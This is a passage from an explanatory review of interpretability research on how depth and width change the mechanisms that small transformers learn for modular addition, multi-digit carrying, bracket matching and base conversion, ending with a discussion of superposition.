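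The researchers downloaded the original Clock and Pizza models from 2023, and both produced a disc. So did an MLP that adds the two embeddings. An MLP that receives the embeddings side by side produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two inputs separate. After studying 703 one-layer networks of each type, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

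Their own measurements show that the attention rate still matters. The neurons' peaks were distributed very similarly, but not identically, in the two kinds of transformer. The two kinds differed more clearly in how symmetrically they treated the two inputs, although this measure could not always tell them apart. A few first-layer neurons in models with normal attention also contained second-order terms. Zhong and colleagues had therefore detected a real difference, but it appears to be one of degree rather than a difference between two unrelated algorithms.

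The study also compared 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers. In the transformers, the first layer usually formed a disc, however many layers the network had. Later layers either still formed a disc or already formed a circle that represents the answer. Added layers therefore gave these networks intermediate stages between the disc and the circle. The exact layer where the disc becomes a circle is uncertain, because the method can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc.

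### Did depth change the mechanism or only its description?

In networks with up to four layers, depth seems to have changed the details of the mechanism more than the overall strategy. The deeper models still represented numbers as waves and combined a few frequencies to find the answer. But an analyst who looked for clean circles in the embeddings, or expected every neuron to follow the first-layer formula, would often have missed this strategy.

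That conclusion depends partly on how loosely one defines the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is simple because their definition of approximate cosets is powerful. Any neuron that follows a wave and outputs zero where the wave is negative will respond to an approximate coset, so very different circuits can count as the same algorithm. An analyst who knows the algorithm can look for waves and group the neurons by frequency, but must still work out how each layer combines them.

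No one has directly explained the deeper models that failed the circularity test in 2023. McCracken and colleagues attribute the looping curves to the way researchers plotted the embeddings. In a network trained with modulus 91, one direction followed a clean wave with frequency 35 and another followed one with frequency 8, and plotting them against each other gave a looping curve. But the circularity test scores each direction separately, so clean waves with different frequencies would pass it. A model that fails must have at least one direction that a single wave does not fully describe.

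The deeper transformers had the same architecture as those from 2023 but different training settings, so they may have learned somewhat different solutions. Most of the models that failed the test probably also relied on waves.

### More layers and more numbers

Evidence about mechanisms is much scarcer for models with more than four layers. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained models with up to 16 layers on modular addition but measured only whether they learned to answer new sums. Under ordinary training with modulus 113, all 25 two-layer models passed 95 percent accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 8 of 25 one-layer models. A second layer can therefore make the task easier to learn, even though one layer is enough to perform it.

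The researchers also tested a design that started with sine and cosine waves in the embeddings and kept every vector in the residual stream at the same length. It learned quickly in all 10 runs with one layer and 9 of 10 with two, but in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, where ordinary training still sometimes succeeded. The design changed several things at once and the researchers did not identify the circuits, so these results do not show that deep networks avoid waves.

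Extra layers are also unnecessary for adding two numbers, but they can help when there are more. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied a more general task that includes the modular addition of k numbers. They proved that a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with k to learn the task perfectly. A deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel and finish in about log₂ k layers, so eight numbers would take three rounds. An analyst who understood how the network adds two numbers might then recognise the same operation in each round, instead of having to explain one enormous layer. But Marchetti and colleagues constructed the deep solution themselves, and a trained network might combine the numbers differently.

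## What happened to the integer-addition mechanism when a layer was added?

One layer is enough for modular addition of two numbers, so extra layers have no new step to perform. Ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers has a second step, carrying. In 347 + 281, the tens add up to 12, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6 instead of 5. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small transformers with one, two and three layers on such sums and looked for the parts that handled the carry.

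The models added numbers of up to three digits whose sum was below 1,000, and each digit was a separate token. Unlike ordinary language models, they produced all the digits of the answer at once, and every position could attend to every other. Each model had a 128-dimensional residual stream, two heads per layer and, in the main experiments, 128 MLP neurons per layer. Kruthoff trained them in sets of six with different random starting weights.

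### One layer

The one-layer models never reached perfect accuracy. Partway through training, their attention suddenly settled into a pattern that combined the two digits in each column, and their accuracy jumped. Attention then in effect adds the two digits' vectors, but the resulting vector for 2 + 1 differs from the one for 3 + 0, so the MLP has to learn that both mean 3.

Kruthoff looked for the directions along which the activations varied most. Along these directions, the sums separated by whether a column's digits added up to 10 or more, which determines whether that column sends a carry, but never by whether a column should receive one. Kruthoff concluded that these models did not implement carrying, and that their errors made them, especially the MLP, harder to reverse engineer fully.

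An imperfect model can still be understood. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) explained most of a one-layer model with three heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out each carry before reaching the column that produces it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head adds the digits in that column, another checks the next column to the right, and the third checks the column after that. The MLP combines the three results. Quirke and Barez believe it has memorised all 60 possible combinations, but they did not test this.

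Looking at three columns is not always enough. Quirke and Barez used their explanation to predict that the model would get a rare kind of sum wrong, and confirmed this. The model can do 45 + 55, but it is unreliable on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry must cross two columns that each add up to 9.

Researchers later trained 46 models on addition and subtraction, including a copy of this one, which failed on 1.26 percent of sums. That is close to the rate the explanation implies if the test sums were random, because a carry has to cross at least two such columns in a row in about 1.35 percent of random five-digit sums. Giving the model four or five heads did not help, and neither did using two layers of two heads. A model with two layers of three heads made no errors in a million sums.

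### Two layers

All of Kruthoff's two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, with identifiable parts doing different steps of the addition. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. It also separates totals of exactly 9, since those columns pass on a carry if they receive one. Attention in the second layer then brings each answer digit information about the column to its right, and the final MLP adds 1 where a carry is due. Kruthoff compares this to a full adder, an electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and then the incoming carry. The comparison suggests that a second layer helps because information has to move between positions twice.

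One of the two heads in the second layer, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, always mattered more than the other. Without it, the models still made every necessary carry but often added unnecessary ones. In sums with no carries, 48 percent of hundreds digits and 69 percent of tens digits came out one too high, although these figures varied widely between runs. The head therefore seems mainly to prevent unwanted carries.

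Without the final MLP, by contrast, the models could still add digits but usually left out the carry. When only the tens column produced a carry, they got the hundreds digit right 14 percent of the time, and it was exactly one too low in the other 86 percent. A typical error would be answering 528 instead of 628 for 347 + 281.

The size of the error is much more informative than the drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage could lower accuracy. Kruthoff added 1 to the digits that should have included a carry and rescored them. If this corrects every wrong digit, the rest of the model must have added the column correctly and left out only the carry.

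### Three layers

Kruthoff ran the same test on three-layer models. The table shows how accurate the two kinds of model were after their final MLP was removed. "Off by one" means that a digit was one too low where a carry was due (counting 9 as one below 0), or one too high where no carry was due.

| Sum | Answer digit | Two layers: right | Two layers: off by one | Three layers: right | Three layers: off by one |
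|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries, such as 341 + 217 | Hundreds | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Carry from the tens, such as 347 + 281 | Hundreds | 14% | 86% | 19% | 81% |
| Carry from the units, such as 347 + 218 | Tens | 10% | 90% | 15% | 85% |
| Carries from both, such as 347 + 285 | Hundreds | 14% | 86% | 18% | 82% |
| Carries from both, such as 347 + 285 | Tens | 1% | 99% | 21% | 79% |
| Carry across a 9, such as 347 + 255 | Hundreds | 12% | 88% | 19% | 81% |
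| Carry across a 9, such as 347 + 255 | Tens | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1% |

The final MLP largely kept its role, except in the last row, where the tens column adds up to 9 and receives a carry. Without the MLP, the two-layer models always wrote 9 in the tens place, but the three-layer models almost always wrote the correct 0, so some earlier part of the three-layer models must already handle that case.

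The decision about where to carry was much harder to locate. The activations showed that the second layer began to sort sums by whether a carry was due and the third layer finished sorting them. But removing any single head from these two layers had no significant effect on accuracy, so an analyst who tested the heads one at a time would not have found one that made the decision.

Kruthoff suspected that heads in the second and third layers shared the job, and removed both heads in the second layer and one of the two in the third. In some runs, this brought back the pattern from the two-layer models, which added every carry that was due but were inconsistent when no carry was due. There are only four ways to choose three of the four heads in these layers, but 487,344 ways to choose three of the 144 in GPT-2 small, so trying every group soon becomes impractical. Kruthoff already knew from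 the two-layer result what kind of error to look for, which made this search easier.

This comparison does not show that depth caused the overlap. The third layer also added two heads, and Kruthoff did not report on two-layer models with the same total number of heads. Extra heads in the second layer might have shared the decision too.

### More neurons and more heads

Kruthoff also widened the MLPs. To find the neurons that add the carry, Kruthoff selected those in the final MLP that were more active on sums with carries than on sums without. In a two-layer model with 128 neurons per layer, about 86 of the final layer's neurons (67 percent) met this criterion. With them removed, the model still got every sum without carries right, but every digit that needed a carry was exactly one too low.

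When the layer had 1,024 neurons, about 650 of them (63 percent) were relevant to carrying. An analyst would have nearly eight times as many neurons to explain, but they make up about the same share of the layer and can be found with the same rule. A model with 512 neurons, trained with different settings, had about 282 such neurons (55 percent). Removing them left sums without carries intact but did not completely stop the model from carrying. In sums where both columns sent a carry, it still got 23 percent of the tens digits right.

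Widening did make a simpler test, removing the whole final MLP, less useful. In most runs with 1,024 neurons, this damaged every kind of sum, so the test no longer isolated the MLP's role in carrying. An analyst had to divide the layer into groups of neurons first. But training settings could have the same effect without extra width. When Kruthoff turned off weight decay in the 128-neuron models, removing the whole MLP gave a clear result in only one of six runs.

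Adding heads to a single layer can make its mechanism easier or harder to understand. Quirke and Barez found that in a model with two heads, one head did several sub-tasks, while with three, each head had a distinct role. With four, two heads attended to exactly the same digits, and removing either one raised the loss, so they seemed to share a single sub-task. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found the same pattern in one-layer models that multiplied a long number by a single digit. Three heads divided the work most clearly, and with more than three, several did the same sub-task.

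### Longer numbers

The researchers used the set of 46 models to test whether the algorithm stays recognisable on harder problems. Most had two or three layers, with three or four heads in each, and handled numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Some learned only addition, some only subtraction and some both. The researchers added many more long chains of carries to the training data, and 29 of the models exceeded 99.99 percent accuracy.

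These models write the answer from left to right, so they must work out every carry that affects a digit before writing it. For each column, they calculate the last digit of the sum and determine which of three cases applies. A total of 10 or more produces a carry, a total of 8 or less does not, and a total of 9 produces one only if the column receives a carry from the right. In 347 + 655, the units add up to 12 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so they pass the carry on, which makes the first digit of the answer 1. Subtraction works in a similar way with borrows, and a column with two equal digits passes on any borrow it receives.

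The researchers specified what a part performing each sub-task should look like, including which digits it should attend to and where in the sequence it should act. A program then searched every model for matching parts. All the accurate models had the same basic circuit, but they differed in which head did which job, whether two heads shared a job, and how late they determined the carry. The researchers confirmed the carry's causal role in detail in only four models.

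No single part was essential in these circuits, and the redundancy grew with the number of digits. Yet all the accurate addition-only models had two layers with three heads each, whether they handled 5 digits or 15. A longer problem can therefore make a mechanism harder to localise, and its circuit larger, without any change in depth or width. Counting a head once for each token position where removing it caused errors, the five-digit models used 22 to 30 heads and the 15-digit model used 93.

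The study also allows a rough comparison of circuit size at different depths. The models in this table both add and subtract six-digit numbers, and all started from the weights of a trained addition model.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Runs | Heads used, by position | MLPs used, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 57 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 70 and 75 | 35 and 35 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 60 to 79 | 26 to 29 |

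The two-layer model and the three-layer model that used 70 heads had the same random seed and amount of training. With the third layer, the model used 23 percent more heads and 67 percent more MLPs, although both models made only a few errors per million problems. Adding a fourth head to each layer caused no clear further increase. These few runs are weak evidence that an extra layer enlarges the circuit more than extra heads do.

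Redundant heads also caused ablation to miss useful parts of the mechanism. In a six-digit model that both added and subtracted, the researchers kept only the parts that ablation had identified as useful. The model still got the sign of the answer right but got some digits wrong in subtraction. The missing parts were heads in the last layer. Three of them delivered the same borrow, so changing one had almost no effect, but changing all three changed the answer. Kruthoff had found heads that compensated for one another across successive layers, whereas these heads were all in the same layer.

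### When is a layer missing, and when is it spare?

The number of layers a model needs depends partly on how it writes the answer. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Many of the trained models on it have one layer, including several with perfect scores. Papailiopoulos notes that trained models with one layer do better than those with two layers and the same number of parameters.

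The rules allow models to write the lowest digit first. In *MicroAdder* (2026), Zarechnev and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used this format to train a one-layer model with 57 parameters, which got all 10,010 test sums right. When the model reaches the tens, it has already written the units digit. If 7 + 5 has produced a 2, which is smaller than 7, there must have been a carry. Each written digit can therefore provide a serial step that would otherwise need another layer. Zarechnev and Claude suggest that their model passes carries along in this way. It still needs some width, since it failed with one MLP neuron instead of two.

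One layer may even be enough when the highest digit comes first. Qiu and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy on addition for one-layer models with at least four heads. They tested the models on 10,000 random problems, which for five-digit addition should include about 135 sums with a carry across two 9s. The attention patterns in the study look too narrow for these sums, so it is unclear how the models solved them.

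A spare layer does not always make a model harder to analyze either, because the model may not use it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found that some two-layer sorting models lost no accuracy without their second attention layer, while others with different random seeds relied on it. But in one-layer models with two heads, removing one head ruined the accuracy of all 20 models, even though either head was large enough to do the job alone. Heads that could be removed without loss were more common in models with four or eight per layer.

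Training can also keep a mechanism compact in a model with more layers than the task needs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares two four-layer models, each with one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread across all the positions, and the attention patterns were very hard to interpret. The other model was trained with a penalty on the number of attention links. Its first layer attended to the digits to be added, and its second attended to the carry only when there was one. Both models gave correct answers, but the comparison is based on attention patterns for a few sums, without ablations.

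*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a similarly clear structure in a small multiplication model trained on data with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stored the incoming carry at the position of the space.

Adding a layer can therefore affect reverse engineering in three ways. If the model has too few layers for its task and format, adding one can let it replace an unreliable approximation with an algorithm whose steps happen in separate parts of the model. If it already has enough, the new layer may do nothing, and an analyst can ignore it after confirming this with a test. Or the new layer may share a step with an existing one, as in Kruthoff's three-layer models. The algorithm then stays much the same, but an analyst can no longer find it by removing one head at a time.

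## Can models of different depth pass the same tests with different mechanisms?

In Kruthoff's addition models, a third layer hid the decision about carrying but left the algorithm much the same. An extra layer could also lead a model to learn a different algorithm that gives the same answers. An analyst who checked only the answers would not notice, and might wrongly apply an explanation of the shallower model to the deeper one. Strings of brackets are a good test case because the rule is simple and even a two-layer transformer can apply it in many ways.

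### One task, many attention patterns

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict the next symbol in Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets of several types. After "[", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]". A computer program would normally keep a list of the brackets still open, called a stack. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do something similar by attending to the last unclosed bracket. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model has to work this way.

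They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and nesting level of each bracket. Attention in the second layer adds up vectors from all the brackets so far, and normalisation then rescales the total to a fixed length. Suppose more and more matched pairs follow an open "[", as in "[()()()". The correct closing bracket is still "]". But if each pair left a remainder in the total, the remainders from enough pairs would dominate it, and the model could no longer tell which bracket was open. A model that is optimal on inputs of every length must therefore make the vectors from the two brackets in each pair cancel exactly.

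This requirement leaves the attention pattern largely free. An opening bracket with an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of 1 cancels a closing bracket with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −3. Equal weights with values of 1 and −1 cancel too. The ratio between the two weights must stay the same for every closing bracket the model reads from, but one pair can receive far more attention than another. Wen and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, this balance is enough for an optimal model. Their construction, however, needs an unusually powerful final MLP with six layers.

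A transformer can handle nested brackets even with completely uniform attention. The first layer compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets to find the nesting level, the second layer cancels matched pairs, and the final MLP picks out the innermost open bracket from those that remain. An analyst who looked only at the attention patterns would learn nothing about how this model handles brackets.

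Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points, and all reached at least 97 percent accuracy. On one test string, the attention patterns of pairs of these models differed by about 2.2 on average (the sum of squared differences between attention weights), compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the learned patterns did not look like a stack. But with the simplified first layer built in, the average difference fell to 0.24, so trained models do not always vary as much as the theorem allows.

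### Adding width or layers

The theorem applies directly to wider models because the construction does not depend on a particular width. It extends to deeper models because the extra layers can output zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Every two-layer solution therefore has a deeper counterpart, and the deeper model may have other solutions too. This argument shows which solutions exist, but training may not produce them.

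Wen and colleagues compared trained models with two and three layers, keeping the width at 50, on four versions of the task. The first layer's attention was nearly the same in every run. In the last layer, patterns from different runs differed by 7.0 to 9.3 in the two-layer models and by 23.6 to 25.7 in the three-layer models. The random baseline was only 3.33, because random patterns spread attention thinly while trained models can concentrate it on different tokens. Adding a layer made the final attention pattern much less repeatable. But two layers are enough for this task, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether the third layer's attention affected the answers.

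Reading a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting some of the weights in a large random transformer can turn it into a close approximation of any given smaller one. The large model needs four times as many layers and some extra width. The layers that end up doing nothing can be anywhere, so two models that compute different functions can have identical weights in any one matrix. The proof concerns pruned random networks, so it does not show how often this happens in trained ones.

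Attention can also look meaningful when it has no bearing on the task. A four-layer model trained to copy strings of brackets had heads with tidy patterns unrelated to copying, such as attending only to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require attention, because the residual stream already carries each token to its own output. A one-layer model showed the same kind of misleading pattern, so attention can be misread this way even without extra layers.

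### The same training accuracy, different rules

Different attention patterns might still carry out the same rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested for different rules by training 270 transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
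- NESTED also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones partway through.

EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED both accept "(())" and reject "((()", and the training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that EQUAL-COUNT accepts and NESTED rejects, such as "())(".

The researchers trained 90 one-layer, 90 two-layer and 90 three-layer models. At each depth, half the models had two heads per layer and half had four. The researchers also varied weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training, but the models behaved very differently from one another on strings for which the rules give different answers.

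| Layers | Models | Followed EQUAL-COUNT perfectly | Followed FIRST-SYMBOL | Agreed with NESTED at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

FIRST-SYMBOL is a cruder rule that accepts any string beginning with an opening bracket. It would fail on many familiar strings, so these 18 models must have used some other method on those strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase during training, and Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from that phase and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs.

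The difference between one and two layers fits the earlier theorem that checking for balance takes two layers. But the theorem covers strings of any length, and the strings here had at most 40 brackets, so it does not rule out a one-layer solution. It also does not explain why three-layer models were less consistent than two-layer ones. Only 2 percent of the two-layer models leaned towards EQUAL-COUNT, while the three-layer models ranged from EQUAL-COUNT to NESTED. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards NESTED but one- and three-layer models towards EQUAL-COUNT. Changing only the random seed could sometimes shift a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

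The number of heads had no significant effect at any depth. But the experiment varied width only through the number of heads. The residual stream always had 64 dimensions, so using four heads instead of two divided it into smaller parts without changing the total number of parameters. Adding layers raised that total from about 53,000 to 103,000 and then 153,000. The study therefore shows that adding layers can change the rule a model learns, but it did not test whether a wider residual stream or MLP would also do so.

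### Predicting the rule from inside the model

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as at the third position of "())(". At the end of the string, some heads separated violations from other positions by attending more to one group than to the other. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

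No one-layer model had a hierarchical head. Among the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96 percent rejected most of the strings that break the nesting rule. But about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head, since a model can also reject them using nearly uniform attention.

The researchers fitted their predictors on 150 models and scored them on the other 120. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random NESTED model above a random model of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

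| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a model's settings worked better than examining its internals when other models with the same settings were available, but only the internal signs helped much when the combination of settings was unfamiliar.

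It is easier to predict which rule a model will apply than to find the mechanism it uses. Most hierarchical heads were "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations if the string ends in one and to the other positions if it does not. A smaller group, "violation-detecting" heads, always attend more to violations. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention in each model with uniform attention and retested the models on the unfamiliar strings. Models whose heads detected violations on those strings got worse at applying NESTED, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule whose use they predicted.

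This reversal depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to weaken NESTED. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the size of that drop was a poor predictor of the effect on unfamiliar strings. Testing an ablation only on familiar inputs can therefore miss parts of the model that matter on unfamiliar ones.

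A second experiment used 79 six-layer models of identical shape that turn English sentences into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows grammatical structure moves "does" to the front, while one that follows word order moves "doesn't". Having a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences again predicted the structural rule, though less precisely (76 percent of the models with such a head followed it). Removing these heads changed almost nothing, even though they were the best clue to which rule a model had learned. Models with the same depth and width, and perfect scores on familiar sentences, therefore still learned different rules.

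### Decodable but unused

Probes can make a deep model seem to work through more steps than it does. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where mod B takes the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are 7² = 49, then 500 / 49 ≈ 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and finally 10 mod 7 = 3.

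Three models averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from their training data. Linear probes seemed to find the steps in order. At the position of D in the prompt, Bᴰ was easiest to decode at the start of the network and the quotient a few layers later. The answer was clearest in the last layers, at the positions where the model writes its output. An analyst could easily take this for serial steps spread over the 10 layers.

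Darade and Thorat checked whether the output positions used the quotient stored at D's position. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from there with values from a second prompt. If the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient depends on both. If it differed only in D, the model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So the output positions were reading only which digit to find from D's position.

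A search for the important attention routes found that N, B and D travelled mostly separately to the output positions and combined there. A circuit with about 20 percent of the possible connections between positions, counting each layer separately, kept 93.4 percent accuracy. Of the 18 routes the search found, 17 were the same in all three models. Probes could also decode many of the intermediate quantities from untrained networks, so a successful probe did not show that the model had learned to represent them.

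Darade and Thorat trained one five-layer model for comparison. It reached 99.89 percent accuracy, and its output positions also read only D from that route, so halving the number of layers left this part of the mechanism unchanged. But they did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the two depths could still differ there. They also did not rule out that the models follow the formula at those positions.

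### Shared cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that different circuits can share an underlying structure. If so, an analyst might not have to start again with every model. Schiffman looks for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. He selects directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive, then tests the core by keeping only those directions and, separately, by removing only them.

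The simplest test used three one-layer models with 64-dimensional residual streams. They predicted a sequence that stays in its current state 75 percent of the time and otherwise moves to the next of four states. Each model had a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8 percent, and removing it reduced accuracy to about chance. The three models' cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but a linear change of coordinates matched them closely. The task partly forces this result, because the probabilities of four states have only three independent directions.

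The cores of three two-layer models trained on modular addition all contained rotations, but with different frequencies. As training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. About as many dimensions as before were enough for the task, but Schiffman had to remove many more to make the models fail. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the models had learned the task, the cores stayed small. Longer training can make a mechanism more redundant without changing depth or width.

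Schiffman also examined six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In each, a single direction in the late layers largely controlled whether a verb was singular or plural, and reversing it made the models write phrases such as "all men is created equal". The task about Mary and John needed two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final position, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. The first core lay 25 to 50 percent of the way through each model, and the second 72 to 88 percent. A linear map from the first core to the second, fitted in one model and transferred to another, predicted on average 60 percent of the second core's response to a change in the first, compared with 77 percent for the target model's own map.

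Models with very different numbers of layers therefore seem to carry similar information at similar relative depths. But a core does not show which heads and neurons produced that information, so two models can share a core and still have different circuits. The six models also differ in width, training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

### Comparing models before explaining them

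*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents Congruity, a method meant to establish whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Congruity makes variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear map can translate one model's activations into another's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two count as equivalent. A score of 1 means the method cannot tell them apart, and 0 means it always can.

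Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers from each, with different architectures and weights. Models built from the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method could therefore detect a shared algorithm across different architectures, at least when the researchers had built it in.

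They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the task about Mary and John. Scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. The high scores within families agree with earlier circuit studies, which found a consistent algorithm across Pythia's sizes even though the larger models' circuits had more components. An explanation of a small Pythia model might carry over to a larger one, but an analyst would still have to find the extra components.

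The models in each family grow deeper and wider together. They also have similar training, which could make their activations alike even if their algorithms differed. Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on which parts the researcher alters to make the variants. A finer choice of parts could separate two mechanisms that a coarser choice treats as the same. Researchers have similarly disagreed about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms.

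Li and colleagues have published all 270 bracket models, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. The two- and three-layer models that follow NESTED have the same stream width and training data, so Congruity or core extraction could test whether they apply the rule in the same way.

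## Does more width reduce superposition?

All 270 bracket models had a 64-dimensional residual stream, so they cannot show the effect of a wider one. If a model represented the same features in a wider stream, the features would overlap less and an analyst could separate them more easily. But a wider model may also learn more features, and it may use overlapping features to compute as well as to store information.

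### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. They varied how often features are zero (sparsity) and how heavily the loss counts errors in them (importance). The network gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the sum points in that feature's direction, and a ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

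With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When the features were rarely zero, it stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

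Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose feature A points right and feature B points left along the same line. If only A is active, with a value of 0.8, the reading for A is 0.8 and the reading for B is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0. Errors arise only when both are active. If each is independently active on 1 input in 100, both are active on 1 input in 10,000. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that no purely linear readout can match this accuracy. However rare the two features are, a linear readout leaves at least half the variation in each unexplained.

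In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The other two features get readings of −0.81, which the ReLU removes.

With five dimensions, each feature would have its own, and the interference would disappear. So extra width does reduce superposition for a fixed set of features. The definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues had in mind relies on this, since it counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it.

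### How fast interference falls

In a space with many dimensions, even random directions barely overlap. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the space until the first lies along an axis. Their overlap is then the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and the typical overlap is 1/√d.

Suppose 20 other features are active, each with a value of 1. Their overlaps with the feature being read are positive or negative at random and partly cancel, so together they typically shift the reading by √(20/d). That is 0.40 with 128 dimensions and 0.10 with 2,048, while a feature that is present gives a reading of 1.

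This fourfold reduction makes errors much rarer. Suppose the next layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and the disturbances follow a bell curve. With 128 dimensions, an absent feature would pass the threshold about 10 percent of the time. With 2,048, it would pass about once in 5 million readings. If 100,000 features were absent, the narrower model would wrongly detect about 10,000 and the wider one usually none.

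These are typical cases. If all 20 disturbances had the same sign, they would add up to 20/√d, which is 0.44 even with 2,048 dimensions. This helps explain why, according to the survey by Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

The calculation also assumes that the number of active features stays at 20. A wider model has room to learn rarer and more specific features, and several of these may be active at once. If the number of active features grows in proportion to the width, the typical disturbance does not fall.

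| Stream dimensions | Disturbance with 20 active features | Active features, if proportional to width | Disturbance in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 320 | 0.40 |

The effect also depends on which part of the model gets wider. Widening the residual stream gives features more dimensions, but widening only the MLPs adds neurons that write to the same stream, which could crowd more features into the same dimensions.

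### Storing features and computing with them

The toy networks only store features and read them back. A language model also has to combine them, for example to detect when a text is Python code and a string is open. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must detect every pair in a set of yes-or-no features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and so outputs 1 only if both features are present.

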